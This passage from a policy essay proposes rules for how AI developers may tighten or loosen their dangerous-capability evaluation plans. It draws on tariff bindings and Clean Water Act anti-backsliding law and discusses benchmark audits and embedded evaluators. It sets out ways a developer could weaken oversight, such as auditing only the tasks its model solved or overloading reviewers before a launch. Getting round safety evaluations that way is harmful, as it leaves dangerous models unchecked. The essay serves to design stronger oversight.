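Trade Treasury Payments' *Bound tariff vs applied tariffs in developed vs developing countries* lists Morocco with an average applied tariff of 12.3% and full coverage, and Cameroon with an average of 17.9% and coverage of 0.2%, a figure that presumably excludes agriculture. An AI developer could keep its freedom in the same two ways, by setting a threshold far above the one it uses or leaving a hazard out of the plan.

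But there are possible explanations for the gaps besides fear of commitment. Some governments may have made a reasonable promise and then cut their tariffs further, which would widen the gap even though the original commitment wasn't weak. Governments may also want room to respond to an economic shock or pressure from a domestic industry, and their trading partners may accept this because no treaty can cover every future event.

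Bargaining power also matters. A country that buys a large share of the world's supply of a product can push down the price foreign exporters receive by raising its tariff, so those exporters' governments have more reason to insist on a low bound rate. Importers with more market power do tend to have lower bound rates and smaller gaps. This suggests that the strength of a commitment depends partly on how hard the other side pushes for it, so a reviewer with real power over the first plan may be able to secure a stronger commitment.

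A bound rate set well above the applied tariff still has some value. Governments are less likely to raise a tariff they have bound than one they haven't, although this effect weakens as the gap between the two rates grows. Even a high ceiling limits an exporter's worst-case losses, which can make it worthwhile to enter a market. Similarly, a developer that uses a threshold of 20% but promises only to stay at or below 30% can move to 25% without breaking the promise, but not to 50%.

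The comparison with AI is imperfect because a country's applied tariffs are public, while a reviewer may not know which tests a developer already runs. This makes it hard to measure the gap between the tests the developer runs and the tests its plan promises.

### How to get a stronger first plan

#### A minimum plan

The law, or an agreement among developers, could set a minimum that every first plan must meet. This is the only direct way to require a test that no developer would volunteer because its alarms would be too expensive. It also protects a careful developer from losing business to a rival with a weaker plan.

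The minimum should include only what evaluators understand well, because a bad test in a common minimum would burden every developer and be hard to remove. It could name the hazards, set a basic level of elicitation and require a numerical threshold for each test, but leave the choice of tasks to the developer and reviewer. The nuclear planning standards are broad for a similar reason.

Much of the minimum could come from existing practice. The grades from Stelling and colleagues showed that the best governance practices already in use together cover far more than the typical framework does, so a minimum drawn from them could be strict and still achievable.

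Developers may promise only the minimum. If the law requires one attempt per task, a developer that would have promised five may promise one. Raising the minimum whenever a developer does better would bring back the ratchet effect, so it would probably be better to revise it on a fixed schedule.

#### Independent review of the first plan

A reviewer can ask for more than the minimum where a particular developer's models need it. The reviewer could find out what the developer is holding back by asking for a list of every dangerous-capability test the developer ran on its previous model, with a reason for each one it left out of the plan. If the developer ran ten attempts per task last time and now offers one, it would have to explain why. It might have a good answer, for example that the extra attempts were an experiment and added nothing.

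The reviewer shouldn't insist on every test in that list. If it did, developers would learn to run fewer tests before negotiating, just as the factory manager produces less before the planner sets a target. The reviewer could promise in advance that an experimental test will stay voluntary for a stated period, whatever its results. The planner in Freixas and colleagues' model doesn't make this kind of commitment.

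This remedy also depends on what happens if the two sides can't agree. A reviewer that can block a release can insist on a good plan. But if the developer can release its model without a plan, the reviewer may accept a weak one because it is better than nothing.

#### Trial tests

A developer could add a test on trial and decide later whether to make it binding. Suppose six months of use reveal 80% of bad tests, and the developer can withdraw those without review. The chance of being left with a bad test then falls from 30% to 6%. Even if the developer could never remove a test after the trial, adopting it would be worth 5.2 (7 − 0.06 × 30). If the developer could remove it through a review that subtracts 8 from the value, adopting it would be worth about 6.5. Both are higher than the 4.6 for a test that can be removed only through review from the first day.

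A trial would be easy to abuse without three conditions:

- The trial test must be an addition, so every existing test stays in force.
- The test becomes binding on a set date unless the developer withdraws it and gives a written reason.
- The ban on dropping a tightening while a model awaits release applies to the trial test too.

The parties also have to decide what an alarm does during the trial. If it automatically stops a release, the developer has much the same reason to avoid the test as before. If it has no effect, the developer could release a model that a sound test had just identified as dangerous. A reasonable middle course is to require the developer to report the alarm and wait while the reviewer examines it. The release would stop only if the reviewer found the alarm credible.

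Trials suit new tests for poorly understood hazards. There is little reason to allow one for an established hacking test, because evaluators have already had time to find its faults. If established tests could have trials too, a developer could label its whole first plan experimental.

#### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits the damage from a bad test without requiring anyone to approve its removal. Suppose the damage of 30 builds up evenly over six years. If every commitment lapsed after two years unless the developer renewed it, a bad test would do 10 in damage. Because the developer could renew a sound test and keep its benefits, the expected value of adopting the test would be 4, close to the 4.6 it would have with a review.

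But a developer could also let a sound test lapse because its next model was likely to fail. The developer would know the expiry date years ahead and could schedule a release for the week after. Expiry loosens the plan by default, which defeats the purpose of the one-way rule.

The plan could prevent this by letting a test expire only when the developer has an approved replacement for the same hazard. No test should expire while a model is awaiting a release decision. With those limits, an expiry date mostly forces the two sides to reconsider old tests on time. That is useful, but the developer can no longer count on a test ending, so the expiry date does less to encourage a generous first plan.

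#### A new plan for each model

The developer and reviewer could instead write a new plan for every major model. Each commitment would last only for that model's testing and release, so a developer would risk little by including an unproven test. Each new plan could also cover new attacks and use better elicitation.

The drawback is that every plan would count as a first plan, so a developer could allow one model ten attempts per task and the next model only one without the change counting as a loosening. The developer and the reviewer would also be negotiating when the developer was most eager to release, and a reviewer with few staff might accept a poor plan to avoid causing a delay.

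Frequent renewal also makes the ratchet effect more likely, because the reviewer sees how easily the developer met one plan just before negotiating the next. A developer might therefore make its tests look more difficult and expensive than they were.

Starting each model's negotiation from the previous plan would solve the first problem. The developer would keep every test from the last model unless the reviewer agreed to remove it. This is the one-way rule with a scheduled review for each model. It gives the developer a predictable chance to propose removals, but it takes more of the reviewer's time.

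#### Cheaper reviews

The parties can also make a good first plan more attractive by reducing the burden of a fair review. In the original example, cutting that burden from 8 to 4 would raise the value of adopting the test from 4.6 to 5.8. A fixed deadline for decisions would help, as would a published list of the evidence a developer needs to show that a test is bad. Approving requests without scrutiny would reduce the burden further, but it would let the developer remove sound tests too.

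## Reviewing requests to loosen

When a developer asks to loosen its plan, the reviewer has to decide whether the stated reason is true, whether it justifies the whole change, and whether the loosened plan would still test every hazard properly. The developer should supply the evidence, because it holds the test records and gains most from approval.

How sure the reviewer needs to be depends on the harm each mistake would do. If removing a sound test does five times as much harm as keeping a bad one, the reviewer should approve a removal only when it is at least 83% sure that the test is bad. The parties are unlikely to agree on an exact ratio, though, and a reviewer that weighed the harms afresh each time would be slow and hard to predict. A closed list of acceptable reasons for loosening would help, and American water law has used one since 1987.

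### The Clean Water Act's list

Under the Clean Water Act, factories and sewage works need permits that limit the pollutants they discharge. Section 402(o) restricts "backsliding", meaning a new permit with weaker limits than the old one. The text in govinfo's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters* covers limits that an official set case by case before the government published a weaker national guideline, and limits based on a state's standards, such as those for the quality of a river.

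The law then lists its exceptions. EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers’ Manual* (2010), the Environmental Protection Agency's guide for officials who write permits, counts six.

| Ground for a weaker limit | Would it suit an AI evaluation plan? |
|---|---|
| Major alterations to the facility justify it | Rarely; selling a model differently doesn't change what the model can do |
| New information would have justified it at the start | Yes, for example if a test turns out to duplicate another |
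| The permit contained a technical or legal mistake | Yes, for faulty tests |
| Events beyond the permit holder's control make it necessary, and no reasonable remedy exists | Yes, for some unsafe tests |
| The holder received a modification under certain other sections of the Act | No equivalent |
| The holder installed and properly ran the required equipment but still can't meet the limit | No |

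The last ground lets the limit rise to the level the holder actually achieves. Applied to AI, it would raise the threshold for a developer whose model kept triggering the alarm despite the developer's best efforts, which would remove the alarm even if it was correct.

"New information" excludes revised regulations, guidance and test methods. In one of the manual's examples, a sewage works has been breaking its limit on faecal bacteria. The state relaxes the standard the limit is based on, and the works asks for a weaker limit to match, but it can't have one. An AI plan should likewise stop a developer from citing its own revised safety framework as new information. But the plan can't exclude new test methods, because replacing an outdated test is one of the best reasons to change a plan.

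#### The floor

Even with a valid ground, a new limit may not be weaker than the national guidelines in force or cause a breach of water quality standards. In the manual's example, a factory already discharges 100 milligrams of suspended solids per litre and wants its limit raised from 60 to 100. The guidelines would allow 100, but the limit can be raised only to 75, because the river doesn't meet its standard and new modelling shows that a limit of 75 is needed to meet it.

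An AI reviewer should also be able to grant part of a request. If a developer shows that two of its 50 hacking tasks are faulty and also asks for a higher threshold, the reviewer can approve the repair of those two tasks and refuse the higher threshold.

The floor is harder to copy. A minimum plan set by law could replace the national guidelines, but a reviewer has no equivalent of a river model to calculate how far a plan can safely be weakened. The best substitute may be a rule that every hazard must keep at least one test that the reviewer has checked and that can still raise an alarm.

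According to EPA guidance, Section 402(o) also covers only limits on pollution. Separate regulations restrict the weakening of other permit conditions, including monitoring requirements. An evaluation plan consists mostly of monitoring, so its list of grounds for loosening has to apply to the tests, the elicitation and the schedule as well as the thresholds.

A request to loosen a plan on one ground shouldn't reopen the rest of it. In *Texas Mun. Power Agency v. Administrator* (1988), a power agency had asked the EPA to delete conditions from its permit because of technical mistakes. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, looked only for such mistakes because the deadline for a full review had passed. The same limit would protect an AI developer from a reviewer that demanded ten new tests in exchange for repairing one.

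### Five grounds for loosening an AI test

| Ground | Evidence the developer should supply | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty test | The fault in each task, and scores before and after the repair | Only the faulty tasks change |
| Saturated test | Evidence that models above the threshold aren't dangerous | A harder test for the same hazard is already in force |
| Duplicate test | Results from both tests on the same models | The remaining test keeps its threshold and elicitation |
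| Better replacement | Results from both tests, and an independent check of the new one | Both tests run for a trial period |
| Unsafe test | What went wrong, and why better containment wouldn't fix it | No release depends on the missing result |

#### Faulty tests

Faults can survive careful checking. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model repairs real software and hidden tests check its code. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers examine each of 1,699 problems and keeping the best. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

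The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the model couldn't infer from the description. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the problem, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

There are about 82 faulty problems, 16% of the full set. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. Repairing a test so that it accepts more correct answers can only raise scores. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, such a repair would therefore be a tightening and need no review.

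Deleting a problem should require review even when the problem is plainly broken, because the deletion can lower the score of a model that solved it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's reasoning included information from the software's release notes about a setting that the hidden tests required.

The same audit found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions, presumably because they were in its training data. Memorised answers inflate scores, so a developer should be able to get approval to correct for them, but only with evidence for each task.

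A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken too. Some tests rejected good solutions, while others checked so little that incomplete ones passed. For 9.4% of the tasks, this second fault was the one human engineers chose most often. A review that relied more on AI agents found it in 4.1%. Two careful audits can therefore lead to different estimates of how much a repair should lower scores.

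The choice of tasks to audit also affects the result. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered problems that a model often failed, which made sense because OpenAI wanted to know why progress had slowed. A developer facing an alarm has a reason to audit only the tasks its model solved.

Suppose a model gets credit for 10 tasks under the example plan, which is just enough to raise an alarm. The scoring program has wrongly accepted two solutions and wrongly rejected three.

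| Which results does the developer check? | Corrected score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Yes |
| Solved tasks only | 8 | No |
| Unsolved tasks only | 13 | Yes |
| All tasks | 11 | Yes |

Every correction in the second row is accurate, but the result is still wrong. The reviewer should approve a repair that lowers a score only if the developer has checked solved and unsolved tasks the same way. Ideally, the people checking wouldn't know which tasks had been solved.

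#### Keeping a record of repairs

Repairs that raise scores also need a record, because they change what a threshold means. On 11 May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the mathematics benchmark's problems. Epoch released a corrected version a month later. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 of the original 350 and removing 12. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary by the news aggregator Backlist, reports that scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

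Suppose a similar repair to a hacking test raised a model's score from 18% to 24%, past a threshold of 20%. The developer might argue that the parties had chosen 20% with the faulty test in mind and that 26% would now be equivalent. The reviewer could consider this argument only if the developer had kept scores from both versions of the test, preferably for several models. Until the reviewer decided, the 20% threshold would apply to the repaired test.

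The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* is a good model for such records. An entry from January 2026 describes faults in two problems. One was a scoring error, so Epoch re-scored the answers it already had. The other was a mistake in the problem itself, so Epoch corrected the problem and reran it on every model that had scored above 10%. The entry lists the models that got each problem right and the benchmark's new version number.

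An evaluation plan could let the developer use arithmetic to decide which models to retest. Correcting two tasks can change a score by at most two points, so the developer needs to retest only models whose scores are within two points of the threshold.

#### Saturated and duplicate tests

Of the reasons for loosening a threshold, saturation is the easiest to misuse. If every new model solves 45 of the 50 hacking tasks, the models may all be dangerous. Saturation is enough reason to add a harder test, but to raise or remove the old threshold, the developer needs evidence that models can cross it without being dangerous, such as a trial in which amateurs with access to the model did no better at hacking than amateurs without it.

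Two tests of the same hazard that look like duplicates may catch different models. Suppose each catches 80% of dangerous models. If they always catch the same ones, no more models are missed when either test is dropped. If their results are independent, they catch 96% together, and dropping one raises the share of missed models from 4% to 20%.

Running both tests on older models helps to tell these cases apart, but a few models aren't enough to be sure. Even if the tests disagreed on 26% of models, they would have a 5% chance of agreeing on ten in a row. The reviewer should also ask whether the tests measure the same skill in the same way.

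#### Replacements and unsafe tests

The history of SWE-bench Pro is a good argument for a trial period, in which the old and new tests both stay in force, and a worrying result on either counts, until someone independent has checked the replacement. OpenAI recommended the benchmark but withdrew the recommendation after its audit. A developer that had dropped the old test as soon as OpenAI recommended the new one would have replaced one faulty test with another.

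The danger of running a test justifies removing it only if the developer can't make it safe. After the cyber evaluation incidents of 2026, for example, a developer might move a test into a sealed simulation. The plan would still test for the hazard, but the reviewer would need to compare the two versions because the move changes the test.

### How quickly the reviewer must answer

AI models don't stay in the lead for long. Epoch's capability index combines many benchmarks into one measure of a model's ability. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on this index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and about June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. That median gives a rough idea of what a delay means commercially, though it doesn't show how often any one company releases a model, because different companies took turns in the lead.

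A slow review matters most when a faulty test is holding up a release. If the reviewer takes three months to agree that the test was faulty, rivals will probably have overtaken the model, and the approval will be worth little more to the developer than a refusal. The review therefore needs a deadline, and the parties have to agree what happens if the reviewer misses it.

One option is to treat silence as approval. The Clean Water Act does this for permits that states issue. The state sends each proposed permit to the EPA and may issue it unless the EPA objects in writing within 90 days. If it objects, the EPA has to give its reasons and set out the limits it would accept.

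Approving requests by default when the reviewer misses the deadline is fairly safe in that system because a state official has already examined the application. Under an AI plan, the developer might be the only party that has looked at the change. The developer could also exploit the deadline by filing more requests than the reviewer can handle. If a reviewer can decide four requests a month and the developer files twelve in the month before a launch, eight will take effect unread. The 180-day proposal for nuclear plants has a similar weakness.

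Treating silence as refusal protects the plan but gives the reviewer no reason to hurry. A better arrangement is to keep the old plan in force and pass a late request to a second reviewer, chosen in advance. The deadline could also depend on the request:

- one week for a scoring error that anyone can verify
- two weeks for repairs to individual tasks
- six weeks for removing or replacing a whole test

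The review period should start only when the developer has supplied all its evidence. Epoch took a month to correct a benchmark after errors were flagged, so a two-week decision is realistic only if the developer finishes its audit before it files. Reviewers should have to describe what they would accept, as the EPA must, because this could save the developer from guessing and reapplying.

#### Emergency suspension

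Some decisions to stop a test can't wait even a week for review. If testers discover that a supposedly sealed environment has a live internet connection, the developer should stop the test at once and tell the reviewer within a day. But a developer could also abuse this exception by declaring an emergency to escape a bad result.

The plan can remove most of that temptation by counting suspended tasks as solved. Suppose the developer suspends two of its 50 hacking tasks. A model that solves 7 of the other 48 scores 9 and passes, because it would have passed even if it had solved both suspended tasks. A model that solves 8 scores 10, so its release has to wait until the developer has repaired the two tasks or the reviewer has approved a change. If the developer suspends the whole test, every release that depends on it has to wait.

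A suspension shouldn't become a permanent removal without review. The developer could have two weeks to apply to repair, replace or permanently remove the unsafe test. The test would stay suspended during that time and while the reviewer considered the application.

### Who could do the reviewing

The reviewer needs technical skill, enough staff, access to the developer's records, independence from the developer, and the power to refuse a change. No existing group clearly has all of these.

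#### Government institutes and auditors

A government institute such as the UK's AISI has experience testing leading models and doesn't depend on developers for its income. But it relies on developers' cooperation unless a law gives it access and the power to refuse requests. It is also exposed to political pressure, since a government that wants faster development can cut its budget or narrow its role.

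State laws could create a second kind of reviewer, an auditor with a legal duty to report. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let developers change their own safety frameworks, so an auditor under laws like these would need added authority to block a loosening. Auditors often check whether a company followed its own procedures, which takes different skills from judging whether a biology test is faulty. If the developer chose and paid the auditor, it could also replace a strict one.

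#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could see private test runs, which would help them tell whether a developer already knew its model's score when it asked for a higher threshold. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late to catch problems from earlier in development. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the point about access is sound.

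Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

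METR is a more independent choice. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic also said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

The METR team may be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Reviewing requests to loosen a plan is a much narrower job than an audit, but it would compete with the team's other work.

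OpenAI has moved more slowly. It signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In October, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Access is much less useful to reviewers if employees are afraid to talk to them.

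The companies and evaluators have also argued over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

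Under a one-way rule, the reviewer should at least be free to publish each decision, the reason for it, and whether the change would loosen or tighten the plan. Publishing these facts rarely requires revealing trade secrets, and a developer that could edit them could hide a refusal.

Embedded evaluators are well suited to reviewing requests to loosen an evaluation plan. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. A request to loosen contains such a claim, for instance that a test is faulty or duplicates another.

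The parties could have an embedded evaluator investigate the claim and a government institute, or another body that the developer can't dismiss, make the decision. This would take more coordination but combine good access with greater independence. Neither should rule on a test it designed or sells, because it would have a reason to defend the test.

### Would another change rule work better?

The main alternatives are to review every change or to let the developer make any change that leaves the plan as protective overall as before. Under the second, a test of equivalent protection, a developer could drop a hacking test, for example, if a new one made up for the loss.

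Suppose a developer proposes 100 changes over several years. Sixty are sensible and clearly tighten the plan. The other 40 either loosen it or are unclear, and of these, 24 are justified and 16 are not. A reviewer gets 10% of its decisions wrong. A developer that decides for itself whether changes are equivalent makes all the justified changes and half of the unjustified ones, because it has a motive to see them as equivalent.

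| Rule | Reviews | Unjustified changes adopted | Good changes refused | Good changes that wait for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way rule | 40 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 24 |
| Review of every change | 100 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 84 |
| Equivalent protection, judged by the developer | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, reviewing everything stops no more unjustified changes than the one-way rule does, but it requires two and a half times as many reviews and refuses six more good changes. It could also stop fewer unjustified changes. With 80 working days in total, the reviewer could spend two days on each request under the one-way rule but less than one day under full review. If rushing doubled the reviewer's error rate to 20%, the reviewer would approve 3.2 unjustified changes and refuse 16.8 good ones under full review.

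Full review's one real advantage is that it doesn't depend on the developer's labels. If the developer passed off three more loosenings as tightenings and nobody checked, all three would take effect under the one-way rule. Full review would probably catch them. The spot checks described earlier would reduce this risk but use up some of the time the one-way rule saves.

The test of equivalent protection is the most flexible of the three, and it works best when the parties can measure protection directly, as with the nuclear operator's second bridge. Judging whether a biology test protects as well as the hacking test it replaces requires a forecast of future models. Having the reviewer make that judgement would reduce the bias, but it would be harder and slower than checking a single ground.

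Equivalence is easier to establish when both tests cover the same hazard and the developer can run them on the same models. The one-way rule already allows for that case, since a better replacement test is a ground for loosening.
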